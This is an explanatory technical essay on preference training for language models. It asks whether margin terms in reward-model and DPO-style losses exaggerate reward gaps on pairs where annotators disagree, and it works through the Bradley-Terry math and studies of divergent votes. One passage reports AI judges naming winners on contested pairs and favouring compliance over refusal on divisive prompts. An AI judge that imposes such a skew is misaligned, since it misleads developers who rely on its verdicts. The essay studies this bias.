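# Do margin-based training objectives erase legitimate disagreement in human preference data?

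## How models learn from comparisons, and what a margin asks of them

A language model is a program that predicts text. During pretraining it learns to continue documents of every kind, and later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers requests. In one of these stages, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some current variants involve no reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside two other kinds of post-training, imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Comparisons matter most for style and for preferences that are hard to put into numbers, where no program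 can check the result and people differ.

Some training objectives require the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by at least a set amount, called the margin. The worry is that this requirement treats a six-to-four vote much like a ten-to-nil one.

### From one comparison to a score

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers sampled from two variants of the model, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is a 356-word numbered list of factors, and the other is 53 words long and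 mostly amounts to "it depends on the person." Annotators may well pick the long one if they want guidance, or the short one if they are in a hurry.

Meta collected more than a million such comparisons, but no company can ask a person about every new answer a model writes. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that returns a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer. The difference between the scores of two answers is the reward gap, h. To connect gaps with choices, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

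P(first answer preferred) = σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. For a single pair, with h as the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, this amounts to minimizing the logistic loss:

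loss = −log σ(h)

The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it never reaches zero. On a pair with one recorded winner, a wider gap always lowers the loss a little further, even without a margin. The scores stay within bounds because other pairs affect the same weights and developers stop training early. Lambert describes a single pass over the data as the usual practice.

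### From scores to a policy, with or without a reward model

The model that users will talk to is the policy, a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. In classical RLHF the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers with high scores. Without a brake, the policy would drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtract a penalty for straying from it. The policy maximizes

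average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(answer) × e^(reward/β)

with π_ref for the reference model's probability. For any two answers, then, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of e^(h/β) relative to the reference model.

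Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read that formula backwards. If every reward function has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some reward function, and one can solve for it:

reward = β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is expensive to compute, but both answers in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a reward gap made entirely of the policy's own probabilities:

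h = β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, puts this h into the logistic loss from before:

DPO loss = −log σ(h)

Training on it needs no separate reward model and no freshly written answers. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to write the answer, and negative if it is less likely. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every implicit reward is zero, and so is every gap between rewards.

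At the optimum, β in DPO sets how strongly the policy is held to the reference model, as most accounts say, but this description is less reliable for an actual training run. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the gradient and so affects the size of each training step. In Kruzhilov's runs on a four-billion-parameter model with a fixed learning rate, the policy barely moved when β was very small. It moved furthest at an intermediate value, with a divergence per token of 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

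### One subtracted term

A margin γ (a positive number) enters either version of the loss in the same way:

loss = −log σ(h − γ)

With γ = 1, a pair needs a gap of 1 to reach the loss it would have at a gap of 0 without a margin. This requirement is soft, since a smaller gap is allowed and the loss keeps falling after the gap passes γ. At a gap of 0, the slope of the loss is 0.5 without a margin and 0.73 with a margin of 1, so training pushes harder on every pair whose gap is still small. *Llama 2* sets the margin according to how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model, applies the same margin to all pairs.

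Meng and colleagues base their case for a margin on research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes. A classifier can get all its training examples right and still draw its boundary very close to some of them, so a new example that differs only slightly may land on the wrong side. Training with a larger margin leaves more room around the boundary, which typically reduces errors on new examples when training starts from random weights. In Meng and colleagues' own preference training, text quality improved at first as the margin grew, then declined once the margin became too large. Meta instead used a margin because it wanted scores to lie further apart where the answers differed more.

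The argument from classifiers assumes that every example has a true class. If a photograph shows a cat, making a program more confident in that class does no harm. It is much less clear that the 53-word answer about necklaces is truly a losing answer, since one annotator rejected it and another might not have.

Meng and colleagues note that the same term already appears in the Bradley-Terry literature as home advantage, where the visiting team must be better by γ to have an even chance. The home team is known before the match, whereas preference training assigns the advantage after the vote, always to the losing answer. Whatever the margin contributes to training, σ(h − γ) is therefore not a forecast of how people will vote. With equal scores and a margin of 1, for example, the formula gives each answer a 0.27 chance of beating the other, and the two chances add up to 0.54 rather than 1.

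Lambert writes that margins have not become standard practice for reward models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin term after its benefit shrank with more data. Margins are more common among the many variants of DPO.

### The gap that a split vote deserves

To say that a margin distorts a score, one needs an undistorted score to compare it with. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one. Let p be the vote share, the fraction of annotators who prefer the first answer. The calibrated gap is the reward gap whose logistic value equals that share:

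σ(h) = p, and so h = log(p / (1 − p))

If six out of ten annotators prefer the first answer, p is 0.6 and the calibrated gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap is 0 for an even vote and about 2.2 when nine out of ten prefer the first answer.

Reward models can come close to this standard on average. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early paper from Anthropic, compares score differences with how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), however, corrects the probabilities from published reward models for possible overconfidence before using them. It sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each one with the share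 of wins observed in its bin.

A reward model can be calibrated on average, though, and still give the wrong probability for every pair. Suppose it gives the higher-scoring answer a 0.75 chance of winning in each of a hundred pairs. Annotators unanimously prefer that answer in fifty of the pairs and split evenly on the other fifty. The higher-scoring answer then wins 75% of comparisons, as predicted, even though 0.75 is wrong for every pair. This error is visible only when several annotators vote on the same pair.

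### Three ways to arrive at an even vote

Even several votes on the same pair of answers don't show why annotators disagree. If ten annotators split five to five, they may all be indifferent because the two answers are paraphrases of each other, and pick more or less at random because the form has no option for a tie. They may also hold strong opposing views. Zhang and colleagues give the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server". In one answer the model introduces itself as a database server, and in the other it starts to act like one. Both are sensible readings of the request. Or some of the annotators may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a false statement in one of the answers.

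The vote share is one half and the calibrated gap is zero in all three situations, but a developer should not want the same gap in each. Where annotators erred, the correct answer should have a clear lead, and training that widens the gap may even undo the effect of their errors, provided the majority noticed the mistake. Where they are indifferent, a wide gap represents a preference that nobody has, though this does little harm if the answers really are equally good. Where they hold opposite views, a wide gap reflects only one side's view. For such pairs, Zhang and colleagues want a reward model to score the answers as tied, or to give the favoured one only a small lead.

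Legitimate disagreement means opposite judgments that come from differing tastes, values or readings of the prompt. It includes mildly held views but excludes indifference and mistakes. Ratings of preference strength help distinguish opposition from indifference, but distinguishing it from error requires the annotators' reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected such reasons for a different task, deciding how the meaning of one sentence bears on another. Annotators explained each label and later judged whether the label-explanation pairs were valid. A differing label counts as human variation if it has a valid reason and as an error otherwise. GPT-4 was the best automatic method at separating the two but still did worse than people.

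Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that systems should meet a minimum standard of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness whatever people prefer, and that pluralism belongs to the tradeoffs above that minimum. On that view, when annotators split between a flattering falsehood and an unwelcome truth, there is no reason to preserve their disagreement, however sincere it was. This seems right for plain facts, but it does not help with the necklace, or with most questions of length, tone and taste.

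### What it would mean to preserve disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model might handle a question on which reasonable people differ, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

- An *Overton pluralistic* model covers all the reasonable views in a single answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in politics for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. The risk is false balance, if the window lets in views that do not deserve a place.
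- A *steerable* model answers from a particular point of view when the user asks for it, for example that of a certain ethical school. Somebody has to decide which points of view are on offer, and crude ones produce stereotypes.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. That suits simulated surveys. It also repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and for a general assistant it is hard to say which population should count.

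Work on all three continues. For example, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system had to merge the outputs of several models.

A calibrated gap guarantees none of the three. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either answer in the pair with a vote share of 0.6. By the formula for the best policy, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by e^(0.41/β). With β = 1, the policy writes the two answers in a ratio of 60 to 40, which is a small example of distributional pluralism. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 98 to 2. The scores match the vote in both cases and neither involves a margin; the ratios differ because a smaller β ties the policy less tightly to the reference model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the same point more generally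 in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats preference training as a kind of election. They note that policy training can magnify gaps that looked minor in the reward model. They also observe that many developers reduce the votes on a pair to a majority label before training begins, which removes the split before any loss can act on it.

Margins therefore raise two questions. The first is whether the margin moves the learned gap further from the calibrated one than majority labels and the plain logistic loss would on their own. The second is whether any such distortion still appears in the answers users see, after the effects of β, the reference model and the rest of training.

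## What reward models do with comparisons on which people disagree

Most published preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so researchers can't use them to test whether training erases disagreement. The original release of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings from NVIDIA, also left out the samples with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref. Researchers can now check how a reward model scores the pairs on which people disagreed.

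### Two datasets with every vote restored

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs built on 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a later paper on learning preference strength. Four annotators compared the two answers in each pair. Each picked one or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair instead rated each answer's helpfulness individually from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the two scores, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

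They call a pair diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. A pair with only mild preferences in opposite directions is contested, in the sense used so far, but not diverging. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. In 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. Most of MultiPref's diverging pairs therefore have significant preferences on only one side, while most of HelpSteer2's have them on both. Some of the difference between the datasets may come from the annotation forms and the number of annotators per pair, so these rates are weak evidence of which group of annotators was more divided.

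Agreement was low in both datasets. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure, is 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so "significantly better" against "significantly worse" counts far more than "slightly better" against "tie". Quadratic kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The squared disagreement between MultiPref's annotators was therefore still 73% of what random pairing of their answers would produce.

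The annotators also didn't represent the world's population. MultiPref used 189 people recruited through the site Prolific and screened partly by education, and HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000 workers in the United States. All of them were fluent in English. A broader group might well have disagreed more.

### Why the annotators split

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories. The most common was a difference in length, as in the necklace question, which played a part in 38% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format played a part in 20% and 32%, for example when two answers about the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu organized the same comparison under different kinds of headings. Underspecified prompts, such as the request to pretend to be a database server, played a part in 20%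 and 22%. The shares add up to well over 100% because a pair can have several causes.

Some disagreements also come down to aesthetic taste. One user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and received two attempts, neither of which was the correct one. Differences in taste appeared in 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2.

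Other disagreements involve refusals on safety grounds. When a prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejected the idea and the other began to list methods. Such refusals played a role in 16% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and in none of HelpSteer2's. MultiPref draws some of its prompts from a collection of harmful requests, which probably explains the difference.

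Errors in the answers, such as false statements or broken output, influenced 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators may have missed the error, and others may have seen it and thought it minor. The case for preserving the disagreement is weakest for these pairs.

Three of the authors independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately on the causes. Kappa, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is enough agreement to conclude that style matters a great deal, but not enough to rely on the exact percentages. With samples of 100 pairs or fewer, a share of 14% is also uncertain by about seven points or more in either direction.

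A more serious limitation is that the authors inferred the causes from the text of the answers, without asking the annotators. If one answer is long and the other short, verbosity is a plausible reason for the split, but a tired annotator who clicked on the wrong answer would leave the same record. The taxonomy has a category for errors in the answers but none for careless voting. It therefore shows that most diverging pairs offer something sensible to disagree about, but not how many annotators actually disagreed about it.

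### The gaps that reward models assign

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained separate reward models for each dataset, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Some used the Bradley-Terry loss. For HelpSteer2, which has scores for individual answers, they also trained regression models that predict the score. They trained two versions of each kind, one on only the majority label, as is standard, and the other on every annotator's label as a separate example. They then tested these models on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. They also tested two much larger released models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion), but only on MultiPref because both had already been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

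The gap is how far a model rates its preferred answer above the other, whether or not the annotators preferred the same answer. For Bradley-Terry models and Skywork, the gap is expressed as the probability that the preferred answer is better, which is always at least 0.5. For Nemotron and the regression models, it is a difference in points. In the table, an agreed preference is a pair on which no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and an agreed tie is a pair that most annotators called a tie. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the size of the gap is no better than chance at identifying strongly diverging pairs.

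| Reward model | Labels | Test data | Lead on agreed preferences | Lead on agreed ties | AUROC for divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | majority | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry | all | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.438 |
| Bradley-Terry | majority | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry | all | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.489 |
| Skywork | released model | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.494 |
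| Nemotron | released model | MultiPref | 7.33 points | 3.48 points | 0.400 |
| Regression | majority | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 points | 0.86 points | 0.488 |
| Regression | all | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 points | 0.34 points | 0.481 |

Every model gives ties a smaller score gap than agreed preferences, so the scores contain some information about how close a comparison is. But Zhang and colleagues found that the models gave diverging pairs gaps much like those on agreed preferences, even after training on all votes. The regression model trained on majority labels shows this pattern in a milder form. Its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 0.86 on agreed ties and 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between the other two. On the strongly diverging pairs, where people disagreed most, the gap rose to 1.34.

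The AUROC column shows the same pattern, with all eight values below one half, between 0.400 and 0.494. Most are too close to chance for the direction to matter, but Nemotron gave the strongly diverging pair the wider gap in about 60% of comparisons. A likely reason is that answers have to differ a good deal before people feel strongly about them in opposite directions. For example, one answer is seven times as long as the other, or one refuses and the other complies. A reward model gives such different answers very different scores, whereas two paraphrases get similar scores because their texts are similar.

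Training on all votes made the models less confident overall. On MultiPref, the average probability for preferences that annotators agreed on fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The lower figure is close to the 65% rate at which the model's preferred response matched an individual annotator's label. The majority-label model was overconfident, since its rate was only 66%. But the all-votes model was no better at predicting which pairs people would disagree on, with an AUROC of 0.438 against 0.458 for the majority-label model. In this respect it resembled a model that assigns 0.75 to every pair and is right only on average. Keeping all the votes therefore mostly reduced general overconfidence and did little to help the model identify particular disputes.

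In principle the second should have improved too. For a pair with two votes on each side, the logistic loss summed over all four votes is lowest when both answers get the same score, so the training data did favor equal scores. But the held-out pairs are new, and the model has to predict disagreement from the text alone. It also outputs only one score per answer, so an answer that half the annotators love and half dislike can get the same middling score as one that everybody finds mediocre.

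Zhang and colleagues trained all of these Bradley-Terry models with the plain logistic loss, which has no margin. A reward model can therefore score one response in a contested pair clearly higher than the other without a margin, and a developer who removes the margin from a loss should not expect the resulting model to identify disputed pairs. The experiment doesn't show how much a margin would have added to the difference in scores, because no model was trained with one.

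Calling the models "decisive" on diverging pairs also needs some care, because the averages for these pairs mix evenly split votes with three-to-one votes. With four annotators, a three-to-one vote counts as diverging if somebody felt strongly. Its calibrated probability is 0.75, so a model that gave it 0.67 would be underconfident, while the same 0.67 would be overconfident for a two-two vote. The AUROCs are better evidence because they show that the models fail to separate diverging pairs from the rest, regardless of the right gap for a three-to-one vote.

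### Predicting a spread as well as a score

If one number can't distinguish a divisive answer from a mediocre one, an obvious step is to predict two. In the mean-and-variance model that Zhang and colleagues propose, the reward of an answer is a normal distribution, with a mean m for how good people find it on average and a standard deviation s for how much they differ. For answers A and B, the difference between the two rewards is then also normal, with

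mean = m_A − m_B

variance = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

The correlation ρ reflects that someone who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. During training, ρ is set in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

The method then divides the range of possible differences into regions, one for each label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 to a slight preference for A, and one above 1.5 to a significant preference for A. The regions for B are the same with the signs reversed. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators who will give that label, and training moves these shares towards the recorded shares.

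If the difference between two responses' rewards has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and about 23% will strongly prefer each response. The reward gap, taken as the difference between the means, is zero in both cases, so a single score can't distinguish a pair on which people are indifferent from one on which they disagree.

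To flag diverging pairs, the authors compute

|m_A − m_B| − λ(s_A + s_B)

with λ tuned on 500 development pairs. A low value means that the spread is large compared with the gap. On MultiPref this reached an AUROC of 0.615, and on HelpSteer2 0.582. Accuracy at predicting the preferred answer stayed level with the ordinary models, at 0.664 and 0.684, so the extra output cost nothing there. An earlier mean-and-variance method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and doesn't separate slight from significant preferences, did worse on both counts. On MultiPref its accuracy was only 0.533, little better than a coin toss.

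The best result came from a simpler model that works only with individual ratings. It predicts what share of annotators will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and treats the answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. Its AUROC on HelpSteer2 was 0.648, a clear gain over 0.49, but it still scores a diverging pair as less divisive than a non-diverging pair about a third of the time. A developer who used it to remove disputed pairs from training data would throw out many undisputed pairs and keep many disputed ones.

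*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) later proved that the mean-and-variance approach cannot determine both the mean and the variance from choices alone. A vote share of 0.6, for example, fits a mean difference of 0.25 with a spread of 1, but also a mean difference of 1 with a spread of about 4. The paper therefore adds coarse quality labels from other reward models or AI judges, and it reports gains on datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues' model has fixed regions for ties, slight preferences and significant preferences. These supply part of the missing scale, which may be one reason the model beat the earlier method.

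The other weakness is that a normal distribution has only one peak, so it puts most people near the average even when there are two camps and nobody in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does not assume a fixed shape. Its model turns random noise into a score step by step, as image generators turn noise into a picture, and repeated runs on the same answer give a distribution of scores. On answers with several human ratings, the distribution showed more separate peaks as disagreement grew. But this kind of training needs numerical targets, and when only preference pairs are available, the paper creates them by placing the chosen and rejected answers exactly 1 apart in every pair, whether people were almost evenly split or nearly unanimous.

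### AI judges on the same pairs

Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers, both when testing finished systems and when producing training labels. Zhang and colleagues gave such an AI judge the instructions from Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, and counted how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.1% of agreed preferences, 73.8% of diverging pairs, 76.0% of strongly diverging pairs and 42.6% of agreed ties. The results on HelpSteer2 were slightly better: it named a winner in 64.6% of agreed preferences, 57.3% of diverging pairs and 65.0% of strongly diverging pairs. Again, the judge recognized many of the pairs that people find equal but missed most of those on which they disagree.

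The judge also favoured particular kinds of answer. When one answer complied with a request, the other refused and annotators were divided, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. For ambiguous prompts, the judge gave answers that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, against 6.94 for answers that asked the user what they meant, though both are reasonable policies. Zhang and colleagues then used their rating-distribution model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. Twenty-one of them involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge favoured complying in all of them. The sample is small, but a company that tuned its model to this benchmark would train it to favour compliance without any collective decision about whether it should.

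They propose leaving such prompts out of general benchmarks, which removes an unfair penalty but also hides the disagreement. Another option is to train the judges differently. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes models to predict the distribution of human preferences and finds that this works much better than prompting them to state their confidence. A nine-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning that rewards accurate probabilities reached a mean squared error of 0.076, which is still a typical error of about 28 percentage points.

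Standard evaluations can hide how badly AI judges handle contested items. A label pooled from several people's ratings is more stable than any one person's rating, so an AI judge may look superhuman if it agrees with the pooled label more often than two people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) instead compares humans and AI judges against the same kind of target. The judges' apparent lead on contested items did not hold up, and humans did better overall on all three benchmarks studied. Two of the benchmarks cover summaries of code and descriptions of code changes, so the result is not limited to chat.

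### Whether the disagreement is noise

This matters less if the split votes are mostly accidental. The fact that people do not always agree with themselves could support this view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight.

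Random error alone could produce as much disagreement as MultiPref contains. Suppose that all annotators have identical tastes, and that each picks the better answer with probability q, independently every time. A person then repeats an earlier choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8. Four such annotators are unanimous with probability 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴, or about 0.41, so about 59% of pairs would show opposing votes without any difference in taste. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge.

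The calculation exaggerates the noise, since some participants who did not repeat their choice had moved to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. MultiPref's rule also requires at least one strong preference, and 75 comparisons by ten people are a small sample. Still, the frequency of split votes does not prove that people's values differ, so the claim by Zhang and colleagues that most disagreement comes from individual tastes depends on their interpretation of its causes.

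Better evidence requires some record of what annotators were looking at. HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, includes one, because the three crowdworkers who labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal also highlighted the words that led them to the label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the posts on which annotators were split between hate speech and offensive, which made up 43% of all contested posts in the test set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between highlights averaged 0.586 for annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 for those who chose the same label, a difference well within chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. If inattention had caused the split, annotators who chose different labels should have tended to highlight different words.

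Three classifiers in the same study offer a parallel to the reward models. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one on majority labels, one on soft labels (a two-to-one vote becomes 0.67 and 0.33), and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, averaged at the end. On misclassified posts that fell between hate speech and offensive, the three models gave their chosen label an average probability of 0.710, 0.648 and 0.495, respectively. Majority voting therefore produced the most confident mistakes, again without a margin. But softer labels hardly changed accuracy. The first two models were right on about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of contested ones, while the third fell to 55% on contested posts. Accuracy here means matching the majority label, so some of the mistakes match the minority's label.

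Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three annotators per post are too few to tell whether annotators have different thresholds or have misread the post, since any two-to-one vote might include one careless reader. They offer the link to preference training only as a hypothesis. Labeling hate speech also differs from comparing two answers about necklaces, where a person's verdict may be less settled.

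In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) extend the objection beyond careless clicks. Citing decades of survey research, they argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They searched two datasets of human ratings for cases where the same annotator had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, which contains conversations with language models, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded equivalent.

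The authors sorted 44 inconsistent repeat ratings from PRISM by likely cause. They attributed 25 to having no real preference, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, and one to a genuine view that had not yet settled. All 44 were chosen because they were inconsistent, so the result does not mean that most ratings lack a real preference. The PluriHarms analysis is harder to dismiss because less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Averaging over many votes would cancel random error, but it does not remove this error, which runs in one direction.

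If they are right, some of the apparent pluralism in preference data is created by asking the question, and training on all votes would reproduce it. When an annotator has no opinion, the remedy is to give the vote less weight or to ask a better question, whereas legitimate disagreement should be kept. Telling the two apart requires repeated questions or stated reasons, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, have neither.

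A vote that splits because each person wavers gives no more support to a wide reward gap than one that splits because people differ, except when the split comes from mistakes about facts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality between two answers probably produce stable choices, and that someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that one can defensibly train on.

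## A six-to-four vote under different training losses

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues does not establish how much a margin adds to the gap, but we can use calculus to find this for a single pair. Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B, six of them prefer A, and h is A's score minus B's. For each loss, some value of h minimizes the total over the ten votes. The gaps below are derived this way, not measured. They assume that training can set h for this pair without affecting any other pair, and that it continues until the loss stops falling. Neither assumption holds exactly for a real model.

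### All ten votes, with and without a margin

If training keeps every vote, A is the chosen answer in six examples and B in four. In those four, the gap between chosen and rejected is −h. With p = 0.6 for A's vote share, the average logistic loss is

−p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h)

The six votes for A push h up with strength p σ(−h), and the four votes for B push it down with strength (1 − p) σ(h). The loss is lowest where the two balance:

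p σ(−h) = (1 − p) σ(h)

The ratio of σ(h) to σ(−h) is e^h, so e^h = p / (1 − p) = 1.5, and the calibrated gap is h ≈ 0.41. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes it. *DPO Unchained* (2025) names Savage's 1971 theory of such losses as the main safeguard behind reward learning in RLHF.

A margin enters both terms, because every vote now requires its own winner to lead by γ:

−p log σ(h − γ) − (1 − p) log σ(−h − γ)

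The balance moves to

p σ(γ − h) = (1 − p) σ(γ + h)

Writing out the logistic functions, multiplying through and setting x = e^h gives a quadratic equation,

(1 − p) x² − (2p − 1) e^γ x − p = 0

and its positive solution is

e^h = [(2p − 1) e^γ + √((2p − 1)² e^(2γ) + 4p(1 − p))] / (2(1 − p))

When γ = 0, the square root equals 1 and the formula reduces to p / (1 − p). The table gives the solution for two votes. The implied share is σ(h), the share of annotators who would prefer A if the gap were calibrated.

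| Margin γ | Gap for a 6–4 vote | Implied share | Gap for a 9–1 vote | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 3.10 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 3.59 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2.32 | 0.91 | 5.08 | 0.99 |

A margin of 3 gives a six-to-four vote a wider reward gap than a nine-to-one vote gets without a margin. This calculation uses the same margin γ for every vote, as SimPO does. Llama 2's graded margins need a separate calculation.

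An exact five-to-five vote is immune. With p = 0.5 the quadratic becomes x² = 1, so h is zero for every γ: the margin strengthens the push towards A and the push towards B equally. To see what happens just off the tie, divide the quadratic by x and rearrange it into

2p − 1 = sinh h / (cosh h + e^γ)

where sinh h is half of e^h − e^(−h) and cosh h is half of e^h + e^(−h). For small h these are roughly h and 1, so h ≈ (2p − 1)(1 + e^γ). Without a margin the same approximation gives 2(2p − 1). Close to a tie, the margin therefore multiplies the gap by about

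(1 + e^γ) / 2

which is 1.86 for γ = 1 and 10.5 for γ = 3. No other vote share has a larger proportional inflation. With γ = 1 the factor is 1.81 for a six-to-four vote and 1.41 for nine to one, and it approaches 1 as the vote approaches unanimity. In absolute terms the order is reversed, since the same margin adds 0.33 to the six-to-four gap and 0.90 to the nine-to-one gap.

The rearranged formula also shows that the vote share can still be recovered from the gap. Larger majorities still get wider gaps, and a developer who knows γ can put h = 0.73 into the right-hand side to get 2p − 1 = 0.2, a six-to-four vote. So a margin distorts disagreement but doesn't erase it, as long as the loss is computed on all the votes. This helps only if someone makes the correction, and policy training normally uses the gap uncorrected.

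### The hinge loss gives every majority the same gap

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, train a policy on comparisons with a different loss. For one recorded choice it is

max(0, δ − h)

where h is the gap in favour of the chosen answer. The loss falls in a straight line until h reaches the margin δ, and beyond that it is zero. In the original method, h is simply the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, with no reference model. A second term raises the probability of example texts and so keeps the policy near its starting point. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which users of the training library TRL can select with one setting, measures the gap relative to a reference model, as DPO does.

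With all ten votes, a small increase in h between −δ and δ lowers the loss on each of the six votes and raises it by the same amount on each of the other four. The average slope is 1 − 2p = −0.2, so the loss falls until h reaches δ. Beyond δ, the loss on the six votes stays constant while the loss on the four keeps rising, so the minimum is at exactly δ.

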